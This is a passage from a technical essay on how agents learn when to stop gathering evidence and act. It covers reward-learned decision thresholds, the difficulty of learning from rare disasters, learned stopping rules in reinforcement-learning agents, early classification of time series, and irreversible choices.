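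Sometimes the agent can take a smaller step that makes waiting less dangerous. A self-driving car that sees an unclear shape in the road can slow down before it decides whether to swerve. In the medical example, a blood transfusion that cut the hourly risk of death from 2% to 0.1% would make further tests worthwhile over a much wider range of posteriors. The transfusion has its own costs and risks, but it commits the agent to much less than surgery or discharge, so the agent needs much less evidence to justify it.

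## Learning the threshold from reward

When nobody knows the costs or the reliability of the observations in advance, the agent can try different thresholds and keep the ones that earn the most reward. This also corrects for evidence on the wrong scale, as it did in the 2018 network. However, the agent has to make many mistakes while finding a good threshold.

### Why the best threshold is hard to find

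Suppose the agent in the tiger problem doesn't know its sensor's accuracy or the rewards, and has to learn its threshold from one result at a time. With the 85% sensor and a loss of 100, a lead of three earns only 1.2 points more on average than a lead of two. When the agent opens the right door, it earns an average of 7.3 points with a lead of two and 5.8 with a lead of three, because a lead of three takes more listening. The lower threshold therefore looks better as long as no tiger appears. The agent has to try each lead about 1,250 times for the difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard error and stand out clearly from chance.

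The average reward also has a broad, flat peak. The agent earns almost the same reward with a lead of two as with a lead of four, although it meets the tiger about 30 times as often with a lead of two. Reward alone therefore gives it hardly any reason to prefer the safer threshold.

The reward peak is even flatter when there are more options. Baker, Griffith and Lepora (2022), in *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, simulated choices among three or more options and found that decision boundaries of many shapes earned close to the highest reward. An agent can therefore find a good boundary more easily, though it is harder to tell which one is best.

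### Learning from one reward at a time

Lepora (2016), in *Threshold Learning for Optimal Decision Making*, treats the threshold itself as the agent's action. The agent picks a threshold for each of two hypotheses, makes one decision with them and receives one reward:

R = −cT if the decision is right, and R = −W − cT if it is wrong.

Here T is the number of observations, c is the cost of each, and W is the loss from an error, which may differ between the two kinds of error. The average of this reward over many decisions is the negative of Wald's cost function. Lepora reports that simple gradient ascent fails on such noisy rewards and that some more sophisticated search methods are also ineffective.

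One method that worked is based on REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for training neural networks. Lepora builds each threshold from ten binary units. The first unit adds about 5 to the threshold when it is on, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on, which allows any threshold from 0 to 10 in steps of about 0.01. Unit j has a weight wⱼ and is on with probability f(wⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−wⱼ)). After each decision, every weight changes by

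Δwⱼ = β · [yⱼ − f(wⱼ)] · (R − R̄),

where yⱼ is 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off, and β is the learning rate, usually 0.1. The baseline R̄ is a running average of rewards, made up of half the latest reward and half the previous baseline.

Each unit becomes more likely to repeat what it just did if the reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below. Without a baseline, the agent would move away from every threshold it tried, because all the rewards are negative. Any single change may go in the wrong direction, but on average the changes move up the slope of the expected reward.

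For an example that can be worked by hand, suppose there are only three units, which add 4, 2 and 1. All the weights are 0, so each unit is on half the time and the average threshold is 3.5. In this trial the first and third units are on, giving a threshold of 5. The agent decides correctly after 12 observations at 0.05 points each, so R is −0.6. If the baseline was −0.4, it becomes −0.5, and R − R̄ is −0.1. The updates are:

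- first and third units: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × (−0.1) = −0.005
- second unit: 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) × (−0.1) = +0.005

The first and third units are now on 49.9% of the time, and the second is on 50.1% of the time. The average threshold has fallen from 3.5 to 3.496 because this decision took longer than usual.

If the decision had been wrong, with W = 1, R would have been −1.6 and the baseline −1.0. The changes would have been six times as large and in the same direction. The agent would therefore have responded to an error by lowering its average threshold, although a higher one would have made the error less likely. The rule contains no assumption that more evidence means fewer errors. The agent finds a good threshold only because errors are more frequent at low thresholds, and that difference takes thousands of trials to show up in the weights.

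### Modeling the rewards instead

Lepora's second method, Bayesian optimization, makes more use of each result. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the average reward at every threshold and how uncertain each estimate is. The model assumes that similar thresholds lead to similar rewards. The agent tries the threshold with the highest estimated chance of beating the best one so far, then refits the model to all the results.

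Lepora tested both methods in 200 simulated learning runs with equal losses for the two kinds of error and a range of penalties for time. For comparison, an exhaustive search sampled thresholds at random for a million decisions and averaged the rewards.

| | REINFORCE | Bayesian optimization | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Computing time | 0.5 seconds | 50 seconds | 44 seconds |
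| Standard deviation of the threshold | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

At every cost, the threshold found by exhaustive search was within one standard deviation of the thresholds the two methods learned. REINFORCE also learned two separate thresholds for unequal losses, but checking both by exhaustive search would have taken too long.

Bayesian optimization is the better choice when decisions are hard to obtain, because it needs a tenth as many. Its thresholds vary more, probably because it averages over fewer noisy rewards. In a simulator, where decisions are easy to generate, neither method has much advantage over exhaustive search for a single threshold. The exhaustive search took slightly less computing time than Bayesian optimization and was far more precise.

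Both methods learn thresholds that stay constant during a decision. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the work in 2016, objected that most psychology experiments have deadlines, for which the threshold should change over time. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) describes an agent that learns the value of continuing and compares it with the value of stopping, instead of using a preset threshold. In one experiment, this agent received more reward than one that learned "stop" as an ordinary action and did not reliably find the right time to stop.

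Lepora argues that REINFORCE is also a plausible model of how animals learn. In two earlier experiments, rodents judging vibrations with their whiskers and bats judging echoes needed roughly 5,000 to 10,000 trials to become proficient, which is much closer to the number REINFORCE needs than to the number Bayesian optimization needs. But the animals started by guessing and became slower and more accurate, while both algorithms started slow and accurate and became faster. The animals also had to learn what the task was, so the number of trials is weak evidence about how they set their thresholds.

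### How people adjust their thresholds

In one version of their canoe experiment, Khodadadi and colleagues told participants how difficult each trial was and chose the rewards so that the best strategy was simple. In easy trials, the canoe took 65% of its steps in the right direction, and a correct answer won 20 coins while a wrong one lost 20. In hard trials, the figures were 51% and one coin. Each block lasted one minute, so the best strategy was to guess immediately in hard trials and save the time for easy ones. After 40 blocks, 12 of the 26 participants had not learned to do this. In the easy trials, eight still used too low a threshold and seven too high a one.

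With a fixed time limit, a participant who waits gives up whatever they could have earned in that time. They have to learn how much that is, as well as what threshold to use. Khodadadi and colleagues compared ten models of how participants might learn both, and the model that best fitted most participants used a version of REINFORCE. After each trial, the average threshold m changes by α · δ · (a − m), where α is a learning rate, a is the threshold just used and δ measures how much better the trial went than expected. If all trials are of one type, δ = r − ρd, where r is the number of coins won, d is the trial's length in seconds and ρ is the average number of coins earned per second. If someone who usually earns one coin per second spends five seconds winning one coin, δ is −4, so their average threshold moves away from the one they just used.

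Participants also tended to raise their thresholds after an error, whereas Lepora's rule does so only if the threshold was low. Models in which people aim for a particular accuracy did not fit any participant's data best.

Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer had earlier simulated a learner of this kind in *Learning to maximize reward rate* (2014). It began with thresholds that were too high and gradually lowered them until it found the best ones. People can also get closer to the best threshold with practice, but they may need a lot of it. The paper cites an experiment in which participants needed about 14 sessions.

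In other experiments, participants hardly seemed to follow the reward at all. Stuchlý, Malhotra and Ludwig (2022), in *Defining one's boundaries*, estimated participants' thresholds over short stretches of a task whose goal was to maximize reward rate. Most participants kept trying different thresholds throughout, regardless of the reward. They often earned less late in the experiment than at the start, and did not approach the best threshold.

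In *Examining the impact of reward landscape modulation on decision threshold selection*, Stuchlý (2021) varied the penalty for errors so that the best threshold stayed the same but missing it lost participants more or less reward. Participants did not adjust their thresholds systematically, and they were further from the best threshold when missing it lost them the most reward.

People do adjust their threshold when a larger penalty calls for a clearly different one. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) had 60 people watch a pigeon wander toward one of two piles of seeds and guess which it would reach. Fast guessing earned the most when errors had no penalty, but it became the worst strategy when each error lost four coins, and participants raised their thresholds. In a third condition, errors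 used up time instead of coins. Almost any threshold then earned about the same, and participants made no consistent change to theirs.

Kalburge and colleagues conclude that people settle for a good-enough threshold, especially where the reward curve is flat. But their participants had read an explanation of the rewards and penalties beforehand, so some may have worked out that they should be more careful without learning it from their losses.

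### Learning from disasters

In these experiments, a participant with a poor threshold loses a few coins. But if errors are irreversible, learning the threshold from reward causes the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent. In 1,250 attempts at each threshold, the tiger agent meets the tiger about 38 times with a lead of two and seven times with a lead of three.

Rarer disasters cause the opposite problem, because the agent may learn its threshold without experiencing one. Suppose one decision in 10,000 ends in disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster in n decisions is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 61% over the 5,000 decisions that REINFORCE needs and 95% over the 500 that Bayesian optimization needs. The agent would need about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, and about a million to estimate their frequency to within roughly 10%.

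If an agent loses 10,000 points in the disaster, its average reward falls by one point per decision. That is twice what an agent loses by guessing immediately in Lepora's task with W = 1. Yet about three in five agents would finish learning without encountering the disaster, and would set their thresholds as if it could not happen. Lowering their thresholds to save time might make it more likely.

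The agents that did see a disaster could fare even worse, because a single disaster could make them permanently less cautious. In the three-unit example, suppose the disaster happens when the threshold is 5. R − R̄ is then about −5,000, so the weights of the first and third units fall by 250 and the weight of the second rises by 250. After that, the first and third units are practically never on and the second always is, which fixes the threshold at 2. The designer could prevent this jump by capping the loss, but the agent would then learn as if the disaster were no worse than the cap.

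Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty in training self-driving cars. Most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events, and a safer car produces even less of this information. They prove that if ordinary data add nothing to the learning signal on average, then for a one-in-10,000 event, an estimate that uses all the data has at least 10,000 times the variance of one that keeps only the dangerous events, under their assumptions. The result does not carry over exactly to a threshold, because every decision, including ordinary ones, gives the agent useful information about the downside of waiting. But almost no decisions give it information about the main benefit of waiting.

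### Simulation, hand-set costs and fixed error rates

If the agent learns in a simulator, its disasters harm no one and the designer can make them more frequent. *FIRE* (2022), a system for managing computing services on servers that sometimes fail, simulates failures more often than they really occur. To keep the averages correct, it multiplies the learning signal by the event's real probability divided by its simulated one. If a designer raised the probability of a disaster from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the agent would see about 500 disasters in 5,000 decisions, and the learning signal from each would be multiplied by 0.001. A loss of 10,000 points would then count as 10, so the sudden jump in the weights would also be much smaller.

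A simulator can also test a threshold that the agent has already learned. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns to steer the simulated environment toward conditions in which the agent fails. The method estimated the probability of failure with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the baseline methods. Liu and Feng caution that this kind of sampling can become very inefficient in complex traffic. The method also cannot reveal kinds of failure that the simulator leaves out.

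An agent can learn about large losses from smaller ones if the two are similar. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, train an agent to minimize its average loss in the worst cases. They fit a curve to all losses above a fairly high level and extend it to the extreme losses that the agent has rarely or never seen. In simulated financial trading, agents trained this way lost less in extreme markets than agents trained only on the worst losses in the sample. The method suits markets, where losses come in all sizes, but it would not help an agent that has no smaller losses to learn from before a fatal one.

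The designer can also set the loss for each error by hand. If about one error in 100 leads to a disaster that loses 10,000 points, the designer can deduct 100 points for every error, whether or not a disaster follows. The agent then learns from errors, which are 100 times as common as disasters. But the estimate has to be reasonably good. If the designer sets the loss ten times too low, the agent learns a lower threshold and makes roughly ten times as many errors.

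The designer can also choose an acceptable error rate and calculate the threshold from Wald's formula instead of learning it from reward. This usually gives up some reward, and *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* suggests that an agent making many decisions may do better to maximize its reward per unit of time. For the 85% sensor in the tiger problem, an error rate below one in 10,000 requires a lead of six, twice the lead that earns the most reward.

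This approach needs correctly measured evidence, and a tester still has to check the result. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without an error. The agent would need as many cases to have a good chance of seeing one disaster, but the tester can use recorded cases with known answers, where a mistake does no harm.

A designer can combine the two approaches by using the fixed error rate to set a minimum threshold and letting the agent learn only above it. If the agent starts with a high threshold, as Lepora's did, it can lower the threshold as it learns how much waiting reduces its reward. A long run without a disaster might bring the threshold down to the minimum, but no lower.

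## Learning to wait without an explicit threshold

An agent can also treat "wait" as an ordinary action and learn its value from reward. The recurrent agent with a no-op used this approach in the 2018 guessing game and failed at high noise, but later agents have learned to wait this way. Such an agent has no explicit threshold; its stopping rule is spread through its learned values or network weights, which affects how easily a designer can check or change it.

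### Waiting as an action with a value

*Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (Esmaily, Moran and colleagues, 2024) simulates an agent that judges whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. At each step, the agent chooses "left", "right" or "wait". A correct answer earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 50, and each wait loses 1.

The agent keeps a running total s, which starts at zero. Each time it waits, it adds a noisy reading that is positive on average if the dots are moving right and negative if they are moving left, then rounds the total to a whole number. For every total and every action, it stores a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the discounted reward from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterward. These values also start at zero. After each action, the agent updates one of them:

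Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ε · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new total, and the maximum is over the three actions available at s′. The learning rate ε is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An answer ends the trial, so the bracket then contains only r − Q(s, a).

Suppose the agent waits at a total of 5, where it values waiting at −4, and moves to a total of 6, where its best action is worth −3. The bracket is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 0.3, so the value of waiting at 5 rises from −4 to −3.97. This rule, called Q-learning, is model-free, meaning the agent learns from results alone, without needing to know how reliable its readings are. It learns by trial and error to compare acting now with looking again, a comparison that can be calculated exactly with the Bellman equation.

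The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. After training, that action is "wait" when the total is near zero, "right" at about +20 and "left" at about −20. Like people and animals, the agent answers faster and more accurately when the motion is clearer. A larger penalty for errors makes it slower and more accurate, while raising the penalty for each wait from 1 point to 2 makes it faster and less accurate.

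The agent's reaction times during training are less realistic. All its values start equal, so it initially answers at the first step two times in three, then slows down as it makes mistakes. In many experiments, people and animals start slowly and speed up, which the model can reproduce only if its values start out unequal.

The agent in Esmaily and colleagues' model never compares its total with a stored threshold, and in that sense the model dispenses with the decision boundary, as they say. But the agent's learned values imply a threshold of about 20. When Esmaily and colleagues use that number as the threshold in the drift-diffusion formulas, the formulas predict the agent's accuracy and decision times quite well.

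The same formulas show that this agent waits far too long. When the motion strength is 6.4%, it takes about 370 steps to decide and is right 74% of the time. It therefore loses about 370 points by waiting, whereas guessing immediately would lose 15 on average. Even with the strongest motion in its training, 51.2%, it loses almost 100 points waiting for a reward of 20.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalties for waiting forever add up to only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, so never answering has a higher value than guessing. This limit also makes the agent give up on answers too easily. If an answer is wrong the first three times the agent gives it at some total, its value there falls to −13.6. The value of waiting can never fall below −10, so the agent will almost never try that answer there again. If the range of possible totals is too small, the agent learns to wait at every total and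 never answers.

In separate simulations, Esmaily and colleagues removed the discount and compared the agent's stopping point with the one that maximizes expected reward. The two differed by no more than about 10% for some rewards, such as 500 points for a right answer and −1,200 for a wrong one, when the learning rate was low. More often, the agent stopped too early. Q-learning is certain to find the best values only if the agent keeps trying every action at every total and gradually lowers its learning rate, and this agent did neither.

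### Learning the running total as well

Esmaily and colleagues gave their agent a ready-made running total of the evidence. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents that also had to learn to compute this total, starting from video pixels.

The video shows seven dots in an image of 55 by 55 pixels. On each new frame, every dot moves in the true direction or jumps to a random place. The probability that a dot moves in the true direction is called the coherence. It is between 0% and 100% and stays the same throughout a trial. At each step the agent chooses "left", "right" or "wait". A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a wait earns nothing. Answering before the dots appear or after they vanish changes the reward by 0.1, which the paper describes as a penalty in one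 place and a bonus in another.

The network receives the latest four frames. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, measures the motion between frames. Its output goes to an LSTM with 128 units, which feeds an actor and a critic. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

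For comparison, Wispinski and colleagues built a model by hand that adds up the motion over a fixed number of steps. It was right 80.3% of the time with one step, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. The trained agents reached 93.3%, and they began to outperform the one-step model after about a million training steps.

This is much better than the 2018 recurrent agent did at high noise, possibly because the new network has a gated memory and about five times as many memory units. It was also trained without the entropy bonus that may have made the 2018 agent guess too often. The tasks differ too, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

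The task doesn't penalize waiting, so discounting is the agent's main reason to hurry. With γ = 0.99 and 60 steps per second, a correct answer loses 1% of its value each step and almost half each second. Wispinski and colleagues trained 15 agents at each of several discount factors. Agents with higher discount factors took longer to answer and were more accurate. The discount factor therefore controls caution indirectly, and only during training, so a designer who wants a more cautious agent has to train a new one.

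To find out how the agents decided, Wispinski and colleagues examined the network's activity. In 75% of the convolutional units, activity depended on the current motion. In 72.9% of the LSTM units, activity changed faster when the motion was stronger, as we would expect of an accumulator. However, they measured this change between the start of the motion and its first full step, so we can infer little from it about whether those units keep adding evidence over a long wait.

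The activity of some LSTM units appeared to reach a particular level just before the agent answered, and this level seemed to fall as the trial went on. In theory, the threshold should fall in this task, because difficulty varies between trials and there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The same result would be worrying in an agent whose errors had serious consequences, and this task cannot show whether such an agent would learn to be careful.

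The agents also seemed to change their minds. Wispinski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an agent's eventual choice from its LSTM activity at each moment. The prediction sometimes switched before the agent answered. These switches were more common when the motion was weak, and they usually went from the wrong answer to the right one.

In another version, the agent answered by moving a simulated arm to one of two targets. It sometimes started toward one target and switched to the other on the way, as people do. Such an agent can start moving before it is sure, because only touching the target is irreversible. The switches corrected more errors than they caused, although this result was barely statistically significant for the artificial agents.

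### What happens without noise or memory

Wispinski and colleagues made two changes that prevented this kind of decision making from emerging. First, they trained nine agents only on dots that all moved in the true direction. When tested on noisy motion, these agents did no better on average than the one-step model's 80.3%. A single look had always been enough in training, so they never had to learn to combine several. An agent trained in a clean simulator may therefore not wait when its real sensors are noisy.

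Second, the researchers replaced the LSTM with an ordinary layer without memory. These nine agents could not add up evidence, yet they also scored well above 80.3% and learned faster than the agents with memory. Their internal activity suggested that they waited for a single, unusually clear sample and answered based on it alone, a strategy called extrema detection.

Suppose a sensor's signal is +1 or −1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that takes one reading and answers according to its sign is right 84% of the time. If it instead waits for the first reading outside the range −2 to +2 and answers according to that reading's sign, it is right 99% of the time, even though it remembers none of the earlier readings. It needs about six readings on average, whereas Wald's test needs between two and three for the same accuracy. The 80.3% figure is therefore a limit only for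 an agent that can't choose which sample to use, and exceeding it doesn't prove that an agent accumulates evidence.

Esmaily and colleagues found much the same when they replaced their agent's running total with the latest reading. With their usual weak signal, the agent performed near chance. When they made the signal 12.5 times stronger, the agent became about as accurate as the accumulating one but took longer to answer.

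The two strategies can produce similar accuracy and reaction times, so a designer may be unable to tell from an agent's ordinary behavior which one it has learned. The difference matters if the sensor can fail, because an agent that waits for an extreme reading will act on a single one, even if a short circuit produced it.

### Giving the agent a memory for evidence

A designer can build the memory into the agent and let the agent learn how to use it. Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj (2022) did this in *Evidence accumulation in deep RL agents powered by a cognitive model*, using an early version of the corridor task, in which the agent has to turn toward the side that had more towers.

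The agent's memory consists of many units that start at 1 and shrink at different rates. Unlike most memories, this one decays only when a tower appears, so after n towers a unit with rate s holds e^(−sn), however long ago the towers went by. The network uses these values to drive a second set of units, each of which responds most strongly to a particular count. It can also combine the memories for the two sides to represent the difference between the counts. These calculations are fixed in advance, so reinforcement learning only has to connect the result to the agent's actions.

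Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues trained the agents on corridors 300 steps long, then tested them on much longer ones without further training. The table gives the average reward, where 10 is the highest possible.

| Memory | Trained parameters | 300 steps | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counts and differences | 724 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Built-in counts only | 244 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
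| GRU | 100,624 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Simple recurrent network | 34,024 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The GRU learned the original task almost perfectly but became less reliable as the corridor grew longer. An agent that has learned to keep a total over short waits may similarly lose track of it when a difficult case makes it wait longer than it did in training. The built-in memory avoids this, but only because its designers knew that the task required counting. Here, as in the later version of the task, the agent cannot choose when to decide.

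### Rewarding a gradual build-up of confidence

*Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (Subaharan, 2026) adds a term to the agent's training loss and leaves the network unchanged. The agent sees a signal between 0 and 1 and gives a probability of acting, p. During training, a separate calculation smooths the signal into a slower one, z. At each step, z moves toward the signal, covering 15% of the gap if the signal is above z and 40% if it is below, and a momentum term adds to this movement. The extra loss is the squared difference between p and z, so the agent is penalized if p rises or falls much faster than z.

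Subaharan compared agents trained with and without this term in three simple environments. When the signal was noisy at first and then drifted upward, the probability crossed 50% an average of 1.6 times per episode for the agent trained with the term and 5.4 times for the ordinary agent. In the other two environments, it crossed 50% about twice for the agent trained with the term and never for the ordinary agent. The largest jump in probability between consecutive steps was bigger with the term in all three environments.

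Subaharan interprets these larger jumps as a healthy response to evidence. The experiment cannot confirm this because it measured only the shape of the action probabilities. The agents took no actions during the tests, so the results don't show whether they would have acted at the right time or earned more reward.

The network also has no memory. Its only input is the current signal, so it gives the same probability whether the signal has been high for 50 steps or has just spiked to the same level. The smoothed signal z can distinguish these cases, but the network does not receive it. The extra loss can change how strongly the agent responds to a given signal, but it cannot teach this network to wait for sustained evidence.

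### Early classification of time series

Outside robotics and psychology, engineers study the same problem as early classification of time series. A series of measurements arrives one at a time, for example from a hospital monitor or a machine that may be failing, and the system has to assign it to a class. Waiting makes the classification more accurate but delays the response. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, define the aim as minimizing

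Cₘ + C_d(t),

where Cₘ is the cost of a wrong class and C_d(t) is the cost of answering at time t. They describe the problem as a form of optimal stopping.

Most systems for this task have two parts. A classifier gives a probability for each class from the measurements so far, and a trigger decides whether to answer or wait. The simplest trigger answers when the highest probability reaches a fixed threshold. Renault and colleagues included this rule as a baseline in their benchmark and reported that such simple baselines often did surprisingly well.

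*Alert* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the trigger by Q-learning. The reward for waiting from one step to the next is minus the added delay cost, C_d(t − 1) − C_d(t). When the agent answers, the cost of any error is also subtracted. Without discounting, these rewards add up to minus the total cost, so the agent lacks the incentive to wait forever that Esmaily and colleagues' agent had.

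Alert also avoids the difficulty of exploring long waits. The training data contain complete series, and the agent's decision doesn't affect later measurements. Renault and colleagues therefore divide each series into 20 steps and calculate the results of waiting and of answering at every step. The agent learns from all these results, including those of long waits it would rarely have tried by chance. This wouldn't work for an agent whose actions change what happens next, such as a car that brakes.

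The main tests used 30 datasets and penalties that resemble those of an emergency. The delay penalty grows exponentially, and missing a case of the rare class carries 100 times the penalty of any other error. A weight α sets the balance between errors and delay. At α = 0.8, the penalty is 80 points for missing a rare case and 0.8 for any other error. The delay penalty is 2 points halfway through the series and 20 at the end. Waiting one more step at the halfway point adds about half a point.

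With these costs, the full version of Alert had the best average rank at most values of α. At α = 0.8, its average cost was significantly lower than that of the fixed threshold and three more elaborate hand-designed triggers, all fitted to the same training data. It generally answered later, but its lower error costs made up for the delay. When delay mattered most, its advantage was mostly not statistically significant, because all the methods answered early. When the delay cost grew steadily and all errors had equal costs, the methods did not differ significantly.

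Part of Alert's advantage comes from its inputs. The full version uses the predicted class, the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, how high that probability is compared with those in the training data, and the time elapsed. When Renault and colleagues gave Alert only the input used by Economy, a hand-designed trigger, Economy had the lower cost on almost 85% of the datasets at α = 0.8. Calimera, another hand-designed trigger, improved when it received all of Alert's inputs, but was still significantly worse than Alert when α was between 0.6 and 0.8.

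Removing the elapsed time from Alert's inputs did the most harm, whereas removing the predicted class made little difference, though we might expect the class to be especially useful when one kind of error is so much worse than the others. This suggests that a trigger whose required confidence can change during a series has an advantage over one with a constant threshold. A designer could get some of the same flexibility by setting a separate threshold for each step. These thresholds would also be much quicker to train than Alert, which took a median of 123 seconds to fit, compared with 0.05 seconds for the constant threshold.

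### Changing conditions after training

A stopping rule that was right during training may be wrong later, for instance if a hospital becomes busier and delays do more harm. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) tested several triggers on artificial time series while changing the penalties for errors and delay. In one test, α fell abruptly from 0.8 to 0.4, which gave delay more weight and errors less.

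One adaptive trigger kept a running average of the penalty for each possible threshold and used the threshold with the lowest average. It adapted poorly because results from before the change still dominated the averages. A version that gradually gave old results less weight did much better. Alert, which kept learning after the change, also did well, as did Economy, which takes the penalties as an input and needed no retraining.

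In another test, the costs of some errors varied at random from one series to the next. Economy then lost its advantage, because it made each decision using the costs of the previous series. Alert and a version of Calimera did better than the threshold-based triggers. The Calimera version did best, but it had to observe every series to the end to learn, whereas Alert needed only the part before its answer.

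The measurements may also change. In *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) present DQeND, a successor to Alert that combines the classifier and the trigger. Its actions are "wait" and one answer for each class, as in Esmaily and colleagues' model. They compared it with a system that used Alert as its trigger, with EARLIEST, and with ELECTS, a recurrent network trained to balance accuracy against speed. They included no hand-designed triggers, so the experiment cannot show whether DQeND is better than a simple threshold.

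The table gives the total cost over 100 rounds, averaged over five runs, while all the systems continued to learn. An error costs 0.8 and waiting until the end costs 0.2. If the two classes are equally common, an agent that always guesses immediately has a total cost of about 40.

| What changes | DQeND | Classifier with Alert | ELECTS | EARLIEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The informative part gradually moves later | 16.2 | 31.9 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
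| Noise gradually increases | 36.2 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 43.0 |
| The informative part suddenly moves later | 18.9 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| The classes are repeatedly redefined | 33.0 | 30.9 | 25.8 | 32.4 |

DQeND had the lowest average cost in three of the four tests, though some of its leads were small compared with the variation between runs. Its advantage over the system with Alert was clearest when the informative part of the series gradually moved later, because DQeND learned to wait longer.

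When the classes kept changing, DQeND answered earlier and earlier. Renault and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated effect of many updates. The way the agent collects data may also contribute, because it sees each series only up to the moment it answers. Once it has begun to answer early, it rarely gets data on what it would have gained by waiting. Random exploration in 5% of its choices gives it few chances to see the end of a series. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can therefore come to wait less, even if the harm from its errors hasn't changed.

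### Inspecting and changing the stopping rule

An explicit threshold on a posterior shows a designer how sure the agent must be before it acts. The designer still has to check the threshold against real results, because the agent's confidence may be wrong. But the check is simple, and if the agent makes too many errors, the designer can raise the threshold without retraining anything.

A designer has less control over a learned stopping rule than over an explicit threshold. Wispinski and colleagues could get a more cautious agent only by training another one with a higher discount factor. Their critic does provide some information about confidence, because its output just before an answer is roughly an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. These estimates rose as the motion became clearer, much as people's confidence ratings did. This does not show that the estimates are calibrated,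 which would require comparing them with how often the agent was right.

Alert answers when its value for answering exceeds its value for waiting. The difference between these values resembles a threshold, because a designer could make Alert more cautious by requiring a larger difference. But the difference is an amount of expected penalty, calculated with the penalties used in training. If missing a rare case became ten times as harmful, both values would be wrong, and the designer could not use them to work out how much larger the difference should be.

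A fixed threshold also becomes wrong when the costs change, but it is easy to refit. In their experiments with changing costs, Renault and colleagues compared adaptive triggers with a simple threshold that they recalculated at every step from the true costs. The best triggers came close to this reference when the balance between errors and delay shifted. Renault and colleagues call the recalculated threshold impractical because a deployed system usually doesn't know the true costs. But a designer who decides that an error should count for more knows the new cost and can immediately recalculate the threshold from recorded cases.

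A designer can also choose thresholds to meet a required error rate. Renault and colleagues' 2024 survey describes a method by Ringel and colleagues that calibrates a separate threshold for each time step to control the risk of error. Such a threshold can be combined with a learned trigger. For example, Alert could determine when an answer is worth giving, while a second rule blocks any answer whose posterior is below a fixed minimum. This rule is easy to add because Alert's classifier outputs a probability for each class. DQeND outputs only expected costs, so a designer would first have to derive probabilities from those costs and check that they are accurate.

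## When waiting brings no new evidence

An agent can learn by waiting only if useful observations keep arriving while it does nothing. Sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is safe is to take it. Suppose a robot arm has to lift a kind of box it has never handled, and nothing in its camera image indicates whether its grip will hold. Another second of video is equally probable whether the lift is safe or not, so its log-likelihood ratio is zero and the accumulator stays where it started. Being able to act later is therefore worth nothing to the agent, which acts immediately if its threshold is low enough and otherwise waits forever.

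### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call the simplest version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

No agent can guarantee a good result here. Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step for T steps, Hell gives nothing, and there are two possible worlds that are identical except that the actions are swapped. The agent sees the same thing in both worlds before it moves, so it takes the first action with the same probability p in both. On average it loses (1 − p)T points in the world where that action leads to Heaven, and pT points in the other. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more. After one step the agent knows which world it is in, but it can no longer use the information.

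*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent earns a point per step as long as it repeats the safe action, and the other action traps it at zero forever. An agent that starts with the safe action but keeps exploring will eventually fall into the trap. If it picks one of the two actions at random in 1% of steps, its chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps is below 1%.

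Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that Hell doesn't exist. Others compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

If Hell does exist, the agent needs information from somewhere else. A designer might give it a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. The agent might also have a model that predicts the results of actions it has never tried, but the model must not average the possible outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. It proves that a planner given only the average predicted future cannot avoid such an outcome. For example, if wind may push a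 drone into a wall on its left or a wall on its right, the average prediction is that the drone flies safely between them.

### Learning only by committing

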